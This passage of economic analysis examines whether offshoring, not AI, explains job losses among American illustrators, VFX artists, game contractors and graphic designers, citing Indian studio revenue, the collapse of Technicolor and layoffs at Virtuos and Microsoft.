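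Studies that compare illustrators with workers unaffected by AI can still mistake the effects of offshoring for those of AI. Clients can buy illustrations from abroad much more easily than they can replace a stage actor with one in another country. If offshoring grows after 2022, the resulting losses will look like an effect of AI when illustrators are compared with stage actors. Web developers, who also compete with freelancers abroad, would be a better comparison group in this respect.

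Politano lists offshoring among the possible causes of the American losses, and data from supplier countries can partly test this. Indian revenue fell in 2024 and hardly recovered in 2025, though it should have risen if Hollywood had simply moved its work to India. A fall in orders affecting both countries fits the data better. An analyst quoted by FormatBiz estimates that worldwide orders have dropped from their peak by an average of 25 per cent for scripted series and 8 per cent for animated series.

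That check is not conclusive. Indian studios say they delivered more work at lower prices, so some shots could have moved to India without raising revenue there. American producers could also have sent work to other countries. The collapse of Technicolor eliminated jobs in several countries at once. VFX Voice's *Entering 2026, VFX/Animation Industry Balances Uncertainty and Opportunity* (2026) lists it with the pandemic and the strikes among the industry's main shocks.

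In games, working on a successful project does not protect a contractor from layoffs. Fortune (2025) reported layoffs at Virtuos, which had worked on the remastered *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a game that reached four million players in three days. Microsoft laid off more than 9,000 people that same month, many in its gaming division, and also cancelled several projects.

Film and game contracts are also little help in explaining the 16,430 graphic design jobs that disappeared from American payrolls in the year to May 2025. If an American firm lays off a designer and starts buying logos from a freelancer in Dhaka, the change adds nothing to India's animation revenue or the Philippine workforce count. American payroll data would show the same job loss if the firm had started generating the logos itself.
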